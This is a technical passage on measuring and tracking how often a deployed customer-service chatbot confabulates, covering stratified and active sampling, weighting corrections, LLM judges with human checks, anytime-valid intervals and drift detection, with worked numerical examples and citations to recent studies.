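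The safest remedy is for a person to read every recorded failure before it enters the surrogate model's training data or a list of patterns. In the example of 1,000 questions, the reviewer would read about 83 failures and throw out most of them. Checking a random sample of all the questions is a poor substitute, because a 6% error rate looks tolerable even when those errors make up most of the recorded failures.

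### Questions that nobody would ask

A fair objection is that many generated questions are too contrived to matter. As training went on, the questioner for photographs produced convoluted requests, such as one that identified a traffic light by its position relative to both a train and a stop sign. One failure that SEA found concerned the year a particular scholar received his doctorate. The problem may grow as models improve. One failure pattern that ProbeLLM found in GPT-5.2 involved hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy.

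AutoBencher partly addresses this by keeping a general-knowledge topic only if its Wikipedia article has had at least 500,000 views. Human raters judged the resulting questions to be about as important, on average, as those in MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. But a popular topic can still produce an obscure question. One of AutoBencher's examples, on the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, asks about the ratio of carbon isotopes in buried sediment.

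Odd questions can be useful, though. A model that invents a venue for an obscure exhibition may invent a court case in the same way, and a strange question can expose the problem before a customer encounters it. A team can test whether the problem carries over by writing a few ordinary questions that need the same step. If the assistant handles all of those correctly, the original failure can go to the bottom of the list.

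A retailer can also ask its customer service staff whether a customer could plausibly ask each failed question, and how much a wrong answer would harm them. The staff's answers help set priorities, but the retailer still can't use the failures to estimate a confabulation rate, because the program chose the questions for their difficulty. The list of changes planned for next month may be the best source of new questions. If the retailer is about to introduce gift cards, many customers will soon ask about them, so twenty questions on gift cards are probably a better use of reviewers' time than another hundred on subjects where the assistant has already failed.

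## Estimating the true rate from a selected sample

A team searching for confabulations may also have to tell its managers how common they are. The share of confabulations among the reviewed answers doesn't measure the true rate, because it depends mostly on how the program chose those answers. The same labels can still give a good estimate of the true rate if the program selected answers at random and recorded each one's probability of selection.

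### Three ways to spend 500 reviews

Suppose a warning signal flags 5,000 of the month's 100,000 answers, and 1,000 of those (20%) are confabulated. The other 95,000 answers contain another 1,000 confabulations, a rate of about 1.05%. The true rate is therefore 2%, but the team doesn't know that. It can divide its 500 reviews between flagged and unflagged answers in many ways.

| How the team picks 500 answers | Confabulations found | Share of reviewed answers | Standard error of the corrected rate |
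|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | about 10 | 2.0% | 0.63 points |
| 86 flagged, 414 unflagged | about 22 | 4.3% | 0.52 points |
| 400 flagged, 100 unflagged | about 81 | 16.2% | 0.97 points |

The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance error, and an estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the truth. The third column shows the selection bias, which makes the raw share eight times the true rate when the sample includes 400 flagged answers.

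To remove the bias, the team weights each reviewed answer by the number of answers it represents. In the 400/100 split, each flagged answer represents 12.5 (5,000 ÷ 400) and each unflagged answer represents 950 (95,000 ÷ 100). If reviewers find 80 confabulations among the flagged answers and one among the others, the estimated total is 80 × 12.5 + 1 × 950 = 1,950, or 1.95% of the pool. In general,

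estimated rate = Σ (N_h ÷ N) × (k_h ÷ n_h)

where N is the size of the pool, N_h is the number of answers in group h, n_h is the number reviewed and k_h is the number found to be confabulated. This estimate is right on average for any split, provided that the team draws at random within each group and reads at least one answer from each.

The split does affect how much the estimate varies. When reviewers read only 100 unflagged answers, each confabulation they find adds 0.95 percentage points to the estimate. About 35% of the time they will find none, and the estimate will be about 1.0%. If they find two, it will be 2.9%. When they read 414 unflagged answers, each confabulation adds only 0.23 points.

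The most precise split follows from the formula for the squared standard error:

W₁²S₁² ÷ n₁ + W₂²S₂² ÷ n₂

Here W is a group's share of the pool, and S² is p × (1 − p), where p is the group's confabulation rate. Moving one review from group 2 to group 1 lowers the first term by about W₁²S₁² ÷ n₁² and raises the second by about W₂²S₂² ÷ n₂². Moving reviews stops helping when these two amounts are equal, which happens when each group's number of reviews is proportional to W × S. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. W × S is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 for the flagged group and 0.95 × 0.102 = 0.097 for the unflagged group, so the flagged group should get 17% of the reviews, or 86.

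The 86/414 split is as precise as a simple random sample of about 716 reviews, while the 400/100 split is only as precise as one of about 206.

A useful compromise is to read 250 flagged and 250 unflagged answers. Reviewers would find about 53 confabulations, five times as many as in a random review, and the standard error would be the same, 0.63 points. Taking answers from the top of a ranking finds more confabulations but estimates the rate less precisely. If 400 of the month's reviews go to answers that the program selects outright and 100 go to random ones, the standard error is about 1.3 points, because the random reviews alone have to represent nearly the whole pool.

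The team won't know the two groups' rates, but it can guess them from last month's labels or a small pilot. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) took GPT-5.5's answers to about 8,000 exam questions, 80.5% of which were right, and grouped them by the model's stated confidence. They then simulated audits of 200 answers, testing several ways to divide the reviews among the groups. The typical error was 2.46 points when each group's share of the reviews matched its share of the pool, and 2.41 with the ideal Neyman split. Giving every group the same number of reviews raised it to 4.56 points, well above the 2.8 or so expected from simple random sampling. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because it only sorts the answers into groups.

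### Active testing

Sorting answers into two groups makes limited use of a surrogate model that gives each answer its own chance of being confabulated and updates those chances after each batch. Active testing handles this more general case. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues introduced it in *Active Testing* (2021). They pointed out that researchers had worked hard to reduce the labels needed for training but had largely ignored the cost of labels for testing. They also warned that testing a model on the items it is least certain about will probably overstate its errors, especially if the model is overconfident.

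Their program draws one item at a time, with odds that can depend on every label so far. It then corrects for those odds with weights known as LURE, short for "levelled unbiased risk estimator":

estimated rate = (1 ÷ M) × Σ v_m × loss_m

v_m = 1 + [(N − M) ÷ (N − m)] × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1]

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of reviews, and m is an answer's place in the order of review. q_m is the probability the program assigned to selecting that answer when it drew it. The loss is 1 if the answer is confabulated and 0 if it is sound.

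If every remaining answer has the same chance of being drawn, q_m is 1 ÷ (N − m + 1), the last bracket is zero, and every weight is 1. In a large pool, an answer's weight is close to this equal chance divided by its actual chance. In the 400/100 split, a flagged answer is 16 times as likely to be drawn as under random review, so its weight is about 1/16. An unflagged answer is about a fifth as likely, so its weight is 4.75. The estimate is (80 ÷ 16 + 1 × 4.75) ÷ 500 = 1.95%, as before. If the team reviews the whole pool, N − M is zero, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact.

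Kossen and colleagues recommend drawing items in proportion to their expected loss. If the program could predict every loss exactly, this rule would give a perfect estimate from a single review. But it works poorly for yes-or-no labels that the program can't predict well. In the running example, flagged answers are 19 times as likely to be confabulated as the others, so they would make up half the draws, and the estimate would be no more precise than with random review. Drawing in proportion to the square root of the predicted chance of confabulation works better. Flagged answers are then 4.4 times as likely to be drawn as the others, and the standard error falls to about 0.53 points. The original rule is more useful when losses are on a continuous scale, such as how little probability a model gave to the right label.

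The surrogate model should also make different mistakes from the system under test. If a team uses the assistant itself as the surrogate, their answers can never differ, and the program will rarely select the assistant's confident errors. Kossen and colleagues found that it can help to use a surrogate from a different model family, such as a random forest when testing a neural network.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reduced the computation the method needs enough to make it practical for language models. The surrogate is a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and is not updated afterwards. The main experiment tested versions of Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks, such as recognising hate speech. Active testing reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked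 well for a target with 70 billion. Taking the estimate directly from the surrogate's predictions, somewhat as ProEval does, was usually worse.

A company runs its audit only once, so it can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. The researchers therefore used a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the weighted losses and measuring how much their average varied. They also put a nominal 95% interval around this measure of the estimate's error. The interval contained the estimate's true error 88% of the time overall, and in most runs about 94% of the time once there were at least 100 labels. These percentages show how well the bootstrap measured the estimate's precision, not how often an interval for the model's error rate would contain the true rate.

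Another difference is that these experiments measured average log loss rather than a confabulation rate. Log loss penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the right category. A 32% improvement in log loss may not carry over to a count of false answers.

### Adapting the method to generated answers

In May 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues reported this kind of failure in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They adapted LURE to models that write out their answers, using either token entropy or semantic entropy to set each question's chance of selection. Neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the individual weights. A question that is easy for the surrogate has a small chance of selection, so if it is selected and the target model gets it wrong, that one error has a huge weight.

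Their solution is to go back to groups, in four steps:

1. A smaller model answers every question ten times. The program computes the semantic entropy of the answers and the share that agree with the most common one.
2. Questions with zero entropy form one group. The program sorts the rest by entropy and divides them into four groups of equal size.
3. Each group gets reviews in proportion to N_h × (√(p_h × (1 − p_h)) + 0.75), where p_h is the average share of agreeing answers in the group. The square root is a stand-in for S, which the program can't know without labels.
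4. The program draws questions at random within each group, reviewers label the target model's answers, and the program combines the results with the weighted formula above.

With the added 0.75, a group whose answers always agree gets a factor of 0.75, and no group can get more than 1.25. Apart from rounding, no question is therefore more than about 1.7 times as likely to be reviewed as any other. In the 86/414 split, a flagged answer is about four times as likely to be reviewed as an unflagged one. Users may therefore want a smaller constant if confabulation is rare and concentrated in a few answers.

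The estimate is unbiased regardless of how well the groups are chosen. Every question in a group has the same chance of selection, so on average over many repetitions, the rate in each group's sample equals the group's true rate, and the weighted sum of these sample rates equals the true rate for the pool.

| Benchmark | Target model | Labels needed with random sampling | Labels needed with the new method |
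|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 |
| MMBench (images) | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 |

Each row compares the numbers of labels needed for the same precision. The average reduction was 22.9%. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, grouping alone reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with random sampling, and splitting the reviews unevenly increased the reduction to 16%. The ideal split for those groups would have achieved 17%, so a better split could have added little.

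These savings are modest but believable, and they don't require access to a model's internal numbers. However, Liu and colleagues tested responses that a program could grade by extracting a single answer and comparing it with a key. They did not test open-ended replies, where reviewers may disagree about whether there is an error.

### Letting a judge grade everything

An LLM judge can do more than help choose the sample. In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades every answer, people check some of them, and the difference between the two sets of labels corrects the judge's rate. The basic form gives every answer the same chance of human review. Active statistical inference gives higher chances to answers on which the judge is more likely to be wrong. One formula, which Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) use in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, covers both:

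estimated rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [G + (H − G) × R ÷ π]

For each answer, G is the judge's score, H is the human label, and π is the chance that a person reviews the answer. R is 1 if a person reviewed the answer and 0 otherwise, so the team needs H only for reviewed answers.

The stronger of the two detectors from the discussion of rarity would flag 1,994 of the month's answers, 294 of them wrongly, and miss 300 confabulations. The program gives each flagged answer a 3% chance of review and each of the others a 0.45% chance, for about 500 reviews. Each false alarm that reviewers find represents about 33 false alarms (1 ÷ 0.03), and each missed confabulation they find represents about 222 (1 ÷ 0.0045). If they find nine false alarms and one missed confabulation, the estimated total is 1,994 − 9 ÷ 0.03 + 1 ÷ 0.0045 = 1,916 confabulations, or 1.9% of the month's answers.

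The benefit depends heavily on the judge. The next table applies the formula to this detector and to the weaker signal that flags 5,000 answers.

| What supplies G | Chance of human review | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (G is always 0) | Constant | 0.63 points |
| Weak signal, scored 1 if flagged and 0 if not | Constant | 1.0 points |
| Weak signal, scored 0.20 if flagged and 0.01 if not | Constant | 0.60 points |
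| Strong detector, scored 1 or 0 | Constant | 0.34 points |
| Strong detector, scored 1 or 0 | 3% if flagged, 0.45% if not | 0.28 points |

Treating the weak signal's flags as definitive makes the estimate worse than ignoring the signal. The signal is wrong about 5% of answers, while only 2% are confabulated, so the team ends up estimating the signal's error rate, which is larger and harder to estimate than the confabulation rate. Converting the flags into realistic probabilities avoids this problem but improves the estimate only slightly.

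A tuning weight, λ, has much the same effect. The program multiplies the judge's scores by λ and chooses the value that gives the most precise estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this approach to compare translation systems. When unlabelled outputs are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the automatic and human score differences. For a single rate, it is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, which would save about 72% of the labels with the strong detector and 9% with the weak signal. These savings assume the best λ, which a team has to estimate from its own labels, and that estimate is imprecise when the labels include only a few confabulations.

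The judge doesn't always need to grade the whole pool. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the best constant share of graded answers to send to people:

√[(judge's cost ÷ human cost) × D ÷ (V − D)]

D is the average squared difference between the judge's scores and the human labels, and V is the variance of the human labels. If the judge is the strong detector and costs 1 cent per answer, and a human review costs $10, the share is 2.1%. A team with 500 reviews would have the detector grade about 24,000 answers. Grading the other 76,000 would cost $760 and barely improve the estimate, though the team may want those grades to search for failures. When D is close to V or larger, as with the weak signal's raw flags, the formula no longer applies and the best policy is to ignore the judge.

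Choi and colleagues studied an older correction that uses separate estimates of the judge's error rates. In terms of confabulation, it is

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of confabulations caught − false-alarm rate)

Of 56 tested pairings in which one model judged another's answers to text-based exam questions, only six would need fewer human labels than simple random review, even under ideal conditions. On questions with images, none would. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's text answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as ignoring the judge. GPT-5.5 was right on about 80% of the questions, so a judge could score almost as well by accepting every answer. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human work it will save.

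In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used language models to label texts for 37 social science tasks, then tested whether groups of texts differed. With 100 human labels alone, researchers would wrongly report a difference in about 10% of cases where none existed. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised this to 30–40%. Correction methods reduced false findings to the intended level but increased the share of real differences that tests missed by up to 60 percentage points. A team comparing two versions of an assistant could face the same trade-off. If so, an inconclusive result would be weak evidence that the versions are equally reliable.

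### Does uncertainty-guided review beat a constant rate?

The improvement from 0.34 to 0.28 points in the table assumes that the team knows where the judge makes its mistakes. In practice, a program has to predict where they are, and tests of guided review have had mixed results.

In the experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues that comes closest to confabulation, a system answered questions and cited a document. People marked whether each answer was correct and supported by the document, and a small language model served as the automated judge. Reviewing at a constant rate and guided review both did better than human labels alone, but guided review was only slightly better than the constant rate. The judge's estimates of its own uncertainty didn't vary much between answers. A version of guided review given the judge's exact errors did far better on several datasets, so better estimates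 of uncertainty could make guided review more worthwhile.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026) are more sceptical in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*. An earlier experiment on a post-election survey had set the chance of labelling halfway between a constant rate and one guided by uncertainty. When they reran it, a fully constant rate gave slightly narrower intervals. On two more real datasets and an artificial one, the constant rate was about as good and often better. Their mathematical argument for a constant rate is less persuasive, because it considers only rules that ignore the item under review and so can't show that looking at the item is useless.

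*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best recent evidence for guided review. Its program chooses from all the remaining items and updates its predictions after every label. It was more precise than random sampling on five of seven datasets. It was also more precise than prediction-powered inference at a constant rate on four, including both collections of language-model test results. It did worse than random sampling on a survey about online scams and a set of chemical compounds.

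Updating explained much of the difference. The program beat the constant rate on datasets where the first update tended to improve its predictions, and lost where the update tended to make them worse. When Wu and colleagues stopped the updates, the results against the constant rate reversed on all six datasets where they could test this. The comparison was slightly unfair because the constant-rate method kept updating its predictions.

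The good results on language models also came partly from the data Wu and colleagues started with, which showed in detail how well many earlier models had answered the same questions. A customer service team would lack such data because the retailer's customers keep asking new questions.

On this evidence, a team that only wants to know the confabulation rate should probably start with a constant sampling rate and put its effort into a better judge. Guided review makes more sense if the team also wants examples of failures, as long as the team checks that the estimate hasn't become much less precise.

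### Margins of error that are too narrow

An estimate can be right on average and still have a misleading margin of error. In the 400/100 split, reviewers have about a 35% chance of finding no confabulations among the 100 unflagged answers. The usual formula then treats that group's rate as exactly zero. If 80 of the flagged answers are confabulated, the formula gives an overall rate of 1.0% with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 1.2%, which is far below the true rate of 2%.

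Wu and colleagues saw the same problem in a set of 142,404 card transactions, 223 of which were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the nominal 95% intervals from three guided methods contained the true rate only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time. The intervals from random sampling and from prediction-powered inference at a constant rate each contained it 92% of the time. The initial model had given 39 of the fraudulent transactions less than a 1% chance of being fraud, so the guided methods were unlikely to select them. A sample without any of these 39 produces an estimate that is too low and a margin that is too narrow.

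A common safeguard is to choose some answers at random. If half of the draws ignore the scores, every answer keeps at least half the chance of selection it would have under random review, so no weight rises much above 2. All three guided methods used this safeguard, but it wasn't enough when fraud was so rare.

When reviewers find very few confabulations in a large group, the team should use an interval designed for small counts. If none of n randomly chosen answers is confabulated, the group's true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. For example, if 100 randomly chosen unflagged answers are all sound, the rate among unflagged answers could still be about 3%, which would put the overall rate at nearly 4%. Without further assumptions, the team can narrow this range only by reviewing more unflagged answers. All these intervals assume that the team fixes the number of reviews in advance. If it checks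 the results repeatedly along the way, it needs wider intervals.

### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Weighting corrects for how the program chose the answers, but not for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose the true confabulation rate is 2%, and reviewers catch every confabulation but also wrongly mark 2% of sound answers as confabulated. The measured rate will be about 2% + 0.02 × 98%, or nearly 4%, twice the true rate. Reviewing more answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

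How much a single mistake changes the estimated rate depends on the answer's weight. In the 86/414 split, wrongly marking one flagged answer adds 0.06 points, while wrongly marking an unflagged one adds 0.23. In the 400/100 split, wrongly marking an unflagged answer adds 0.95 points.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* describes a case in which a few wrong labels caused the method to fail. Active testing did poorly when the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter surrogate to test a model of the same size on film reviews. They inspected the 136 examples on which the target model seemed most badly wrong and found that 67% of them, about 91 in a pool of 10,000, had the wrong label. Removing all 136 solved the problem, as did using a 7-billion-parameter surrogate with the wrong labels left in. A likely explanation is that the large surrogate was as confident as the target about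 these reviews and gave them very small chances of selection, so any that were drawn combined a large apparent error with a large weight.

A team measuring confabulation shouldn't use the first remedy, because the answers that look badly wrong include the ones it is trying to count. A second reader should check the answers that look badly wrong, starting with the unflagged ones, which carry more weight in the estimate. With the 86/414 split and a 2% false-alarm rate, reviewers would mark about 12 of the 414 unflagged answers as confabulated, and about eight of those would be mistakes.

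The team could instead correct the final rate for the reviewers' known error rates, using the formula that Choi and colleagues apply to judges. But if the team believes the reviewers' false-alarm rate is 2% and it is actually 1.5%, the corrected rate will be about half a percentage point too low, which is a quarter of the true rate when 2% of answers are confabulated.

### When nobody recorded the chances

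All these corrections require every answer in the pool to have a known, nonzero chance of review. Many sensible ways of choosing answers don't meet this condition. One strategy that Baumann and colleagues tested sends people the texts on which a model is least confident until the budget runs out, so the other texts have no chance of review. A retailer that reviews only the 500 highest-ranked answers, or only those that customers complained about, also gives the rest no chance.

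If the program selected answers at random and its code, scores and earlier labels still exist, engineers can reconstruct each answer's chance of being selected in each batch. They should also check which selected answers were never fully reviewed. If reviewers tended to skip long answers, those answers were less likely to be labeled than the program's records indicate.

If reconstruction isn't possible, the team can prove very little about the rest of the pool from the labels. Suppose reviewers have read the 500 highest-ranked answers in a pool of 100,000 and found 150 confabulations. With a method that Choi and colleagues use for partly checked results, the team can be sure only that the pool's rate is between 0.15%, if every other answer is sound, and 99.65%, if none is. The lower limit may still be useful to a manager who believes that the assistant never confabulates.

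Weighting the old labels by topic or warning score treats them as a random sample of similar answers. This works only if nothing else that affected the selection was related to confabulation. If staff picked answers that looked odd to them, the estimate will be too high by an unknown amount.

A better solution is to draw a new random sample from the unread answers and use the old labels as a complete count for the answers already read. Suppose the team reads 200 of the remaining 99,500 answers and finds four confabulations. The team would then estimate 1,990 confabulations in the unread group. Adding the known 150 gives 2,140, or 2.1% of the pool. This estimate is unbiased and uses all the earlier labels, but it is rough, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

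To avoid the problem next month, the program should save each answer's chance of selection when it makes the draw, along with the version of the rule and the list of answers in the pool. This takes one extra column in the review log.

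## Tracking confabulation from testing through deployment

After reviewers measure confabulation in the retailer's assistant, engineers will replace its model and edit its instructions, the company will rewrite its policies, and customers will ask about new things. To learn whether confabulation is getting worse, the team has to compare estimates over time, which takes far more reviews than a single estimate.

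### Setting a baseline before release

NIST's *Measure*, another chapter of the institute's voluntary playbook, suggests that organisations set acceptable limits for a system's performance, plan what to do if the system exceeds them, and compare its performance before and after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, lists baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops from 2025. Workshop participants asked whether teams had established baselines at all and called for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction.

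A threshold needs a margin for chance. Suppose the retailer will launch only if it is confident that fewer than 3% of answers are confabulated. Reviewers read 1,000 test answers and find 20 confabulations. The estimate is 2%, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the assistant narrowly fails. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass this test about half the time with 1,000 reviews and about four times in five with 2,000. The team should settle the limit and the number of reviews before it sees any results, because it may be tempted to move a limit that the assistant has barely missed.

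The test questions are only the team's guess at what customers will ask, so a random sample from the first month of live answers gives a better baseline for later comparisons. If the confabulation rate is higher that month than in testing, customers may be asking harder questions, and the assistant may not have deteriorated.

### Two streams of live review

After launch, the team needs a random stream of reviews to track the confabulation rate and an active stream to find failures. The active stream's raw results can't show whether the rate is changing. Suppose 20% of the active reviews find a confabulation in March and 40% do in April. The assistant may have got worse, or the surrogate model may have got better at selecting failures after training on March's labels. The random stream is sampled the same way every month, so its results stay comparable.

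Properly weighted labels from the active stream can add to the estimate, but the random stream still has to cover the answers that no signal flags. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a November review of 94 sources, recommends a similar combination. It suggests checking a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases to learn which failures a signal misses. Active sampling would then prioritize uncertain cases, high-risk decisions and cases on which two monitors disagree.

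*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a live system at Pinterest with this structure, although it looks for low-quality content rather than confabulation. A model scores the items that simpler filters couldn't settle. Items above a threshold go to human reviewers by default, and the rest pass without review, except for a sample that is audited. The researchers weight each audited item by its chance of audit to estimate how much bad content gets through. The new model let 42% of the items it scored pass without review, up from 20% with its predecessor, while the share of bad items missed, which the company could estimate only because of the audits, fell slightly.

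The audits also matter when the model is retrained on reviewed items, because training it only on the items it sent to people could reinforce its blind spots. In an offline test on six months of data, the researchers retrained the model each month on a mixture of representative, uncertain and recent items, keeping the mixture close to the natural distribution. When the lower-scoring half of the items passed without review, this model missed an average of 13.3% of the bad ones, compared with 17.7% for a model retrained on a representative random sample. This is some evidence for refreshing a surrogate model with both streams, though it comes from only one company and one kind of content.

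Pinterest logs the model version, score, threshold, label source and chance of audit for each item. Tracking confabulation requires slightly more information.

| What to record for each reviewed answer | Why |
|---|---|
| Question, answer, retrieved passages and date | Reviewers can judge the answer again later against the right documents |
| Versions of the model, instructions and document store | Engineers can link a change in the rate to a change in the system |
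| Stream, chance of selection and version of the selection rule | Analysts can weight the labels correctly |
| Warning scores and the version of any LLM judge | The team can tell when a signal has changed |
| Reviewer, version of the guidelines and first label | The team can tell when reviewers' standards have changed |
| Kind of error, seriousness, cause and repair | Engineers can build tests and recognise a failure that returns |

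### How large a change the team can see

Suppose the confabulation rate rises from 2% to 3%. Customers now receive 3,000 confabulated answers a month instead of 2,000, but the team will probably not notice. If reviewers read n random answers in each of two months with true rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

With 500 reviews a month, this comes to 0.99 percentage points. The rise is therefore about one standard error, and a conventional test needs nearly two before it counts a difference as significant. To detect a change 80% of the time, the team needs a monthly sample of

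n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| Rise in the rate | Chance of detecting it with 500 random reviews a month | Reviews a month needed to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 3% | 17% | about 3,800 |
| From 2% to 4% | 46% | about 1,140 |
| From 2% to 5% | 74% | about 590 |

A team that reviews 500 random outputs a month needs nearly eight months before a change and nearly eight months after it to collect 3,800 random reviews for each period. If the team gives 400 of its monthly reviews to the active stream, it will need more than three years for each period.

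Checking the current rate against a fixed limit of 2%, instead of against another uncertain estimate, takes fewer reviews, about 1,750. The stronger detector from the earlier examples, with people correcting its verdicts, could cut the 3,800 reviews to roughly 1,100 a month. That saving would be smaller if the new confabulations were of a kind the detector misses.

The most useful shortcut is to find where the change happened. Suppose all 1,000 extra confabulations concern warranties, a topic with 5,000 answers a month. The rate for that topic would jump from 2% to 22%, and 50 random reviews of warranty answers would find about 11 confabulations instead of one. The active stream can identify the topic, and a small random sample within it can then measure the new confabulation rate.

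### Why frequent checking causes false alarms

A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the team tests each month's fresh sample against a fixed limit, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If it tests 20 topics every month, it should expect about one false alarm a month. Testing a single growing sample at ten evenly spaced points also raises the chance of a false alarm, from 5% to about 19%, even though each test reuses most of the same labels.

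Anytime-valid intervals let the team check the results after each label and stop whenever it likes. A 95% anytime-valid interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate throughout labeling, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing it at one moment fixed in advance.

These intervals work like a bet against each possible rate. To test whether the rate is 2%, a program starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 1.5 for each confabulated answer and by 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.99, for each sound one. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

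0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97 ÷ 0.98) = 1

The bet is then fair, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. If the true rate is 3%, the score tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 1,400 reviews on average, or just under three months. The interval is the set of possible rates whose scores, calculated the same way, are below 20. A full method has to spread its bets over many multipliers, because nobody knows the true rate in advance.

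*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with active selection. Several cheap LLM judges score every item as it arrives. A program uses their scores and the earlier human labels to predict how uncertain the item's human label is, then sets the chance of human review in proportion to that uncertainty, with a minimum chance for every item. Because items are selected for review at random, the interval stays valid even if the judges are biased or make the same mistakes, although bad judges make it wider.

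In a test published in November 2026, the researchers estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. Their method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. On simulated data, the selection rule needed about 10% fewer labels than reviewing at a constant rate. Sending people the items on which the judges disagreed most did much worse than a constant rate.

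Checking results repeatedly requires a wider interval. In the simulation, with a budget of about 2,000 labels, the anytime-valid interval was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 points for an interval meant for a single check at the end. The true rates in all these tests were between 50% and 62%, so the savings may not carry over to a rate of 2%. The guarantee should still hold at that rate, since it doesn't depend on a large sample or a common outcome. That makes the method attractive for confabulation, where ordinary intervals are often too narrow.

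It is slow to detect sudden changes, however. Gao, Hu and colleagues assume that the population stays the same and that every human label is correct. Suppose the assistant runs for six months at 2% before the rate rises to 3%. By then, the score in the earlier example will typically have fallen to about 0.003, and it will take about eight months, instead of three, to reach 20. The team should therefore start a new calculation with each release. Each restart has its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so restarting every week would bring back the original problem.

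### Finding out what changed

A higher measured rate of confabulation doesn't always mean that the assistant has got worse. Suppose it confabulates in 6% of its answers about returns and 1% of its other answers. Its overall rate will be higher in January, when many customers send back presents, than in March, when few do, even if those two percentages stay the same.

| Month | Returns questions | Confabulated, of returns answers | Confabulated, of other answers | Overall rate |
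|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 20% of the total | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| January | 40% of the total | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| March | 10% of the total | 11% | 1% | 2% |

The assistant does not change between December and January, but more customers ask the questions it handles badly. In March, a new fault has nearly doubled the error rate for returns, but the overall rate does not show it. To separate changes in the assistant from changes in the questions, the team can apply each month's topic rates to December's mix of questions. This gives 2% for January and 3% for March. The team should report both the adjusted and unadjusted rates, since customers did receive more false answers in January. With few reviews per topic, the adjusted rates will be rough.

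Warning signals can drift too. If a new model writes in a more confident style, a detector may flag fewer answers while the confabulation rate stays the same. An LLM judge's scores may also shift when its supplier updates it. To check for drift, the program can rescore a fixed set of old answers every month. If those scores change, the signal has changed. If they don't, but scores on new answers rise, reviewers should read more of the new answers before concluding that confabulation has increased.

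Much existing monitoring does not include that step. Naveed and colleagues found that changes in a system's inputs and outputs were among the properties teams monitored most often. Only two of the 94 sources reported monitoring whether the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes had changed. Input shifts don't always cause errors, which can also increase while the inputs look the same. When the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, customers may ask the same questions, but the old answer is now false.

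The remaining possible cause is a change in how reviewers judge answers. If they start wrongly flagging 3% of sound answers instead of 2%, the measured rate rises by almost one percentage point. Slipping old answers with known labels into each batch will catch a large change in standards, but 50 a month are too few to detect a one-point shift. A better check is to collect every answer that reviewers flagged in the two months being compared, about 45 in total, remove the dates and ask a senior reader to judge them again. If that reader rejects many more of the recent flags, the reviewers have probably become stricter. The reader should also check some unflagged answers from both months, in case reviewers have started to miss more.

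### Changing the model, the instructions or the documents

Before replacing the assistant's model, the team can test the old and new versions on the same questions. Suppose the old version confabulates on 2% of questions and the new one on 3%, including 1% on which both do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team would need about 2,350 questions, which means reviewing 4,700 answers. If each version got a separate sample of questions, the team would have to review about 7,600 answers in total.

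The team can save much more by reading only the answers that changed. If both versions make exactly the same claims in reply to 80% of the questions, those replies must get the same verdicts. That leaves about 470 pairs, or 940 answers, which would take less than two months to review. The comparison has to cover every claim, because one invented detail in an otherwise identical reply may be the confabulation that matters. Running the old version twice would also help by showing how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.

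Engineers should run the same test after changing the instructions or the document store. Ideally, they make one change at a time so that they know which one to reverse. They also need to update the answer keys when a policy changes, or the old tests will mark the new version's correct answers as wrong.

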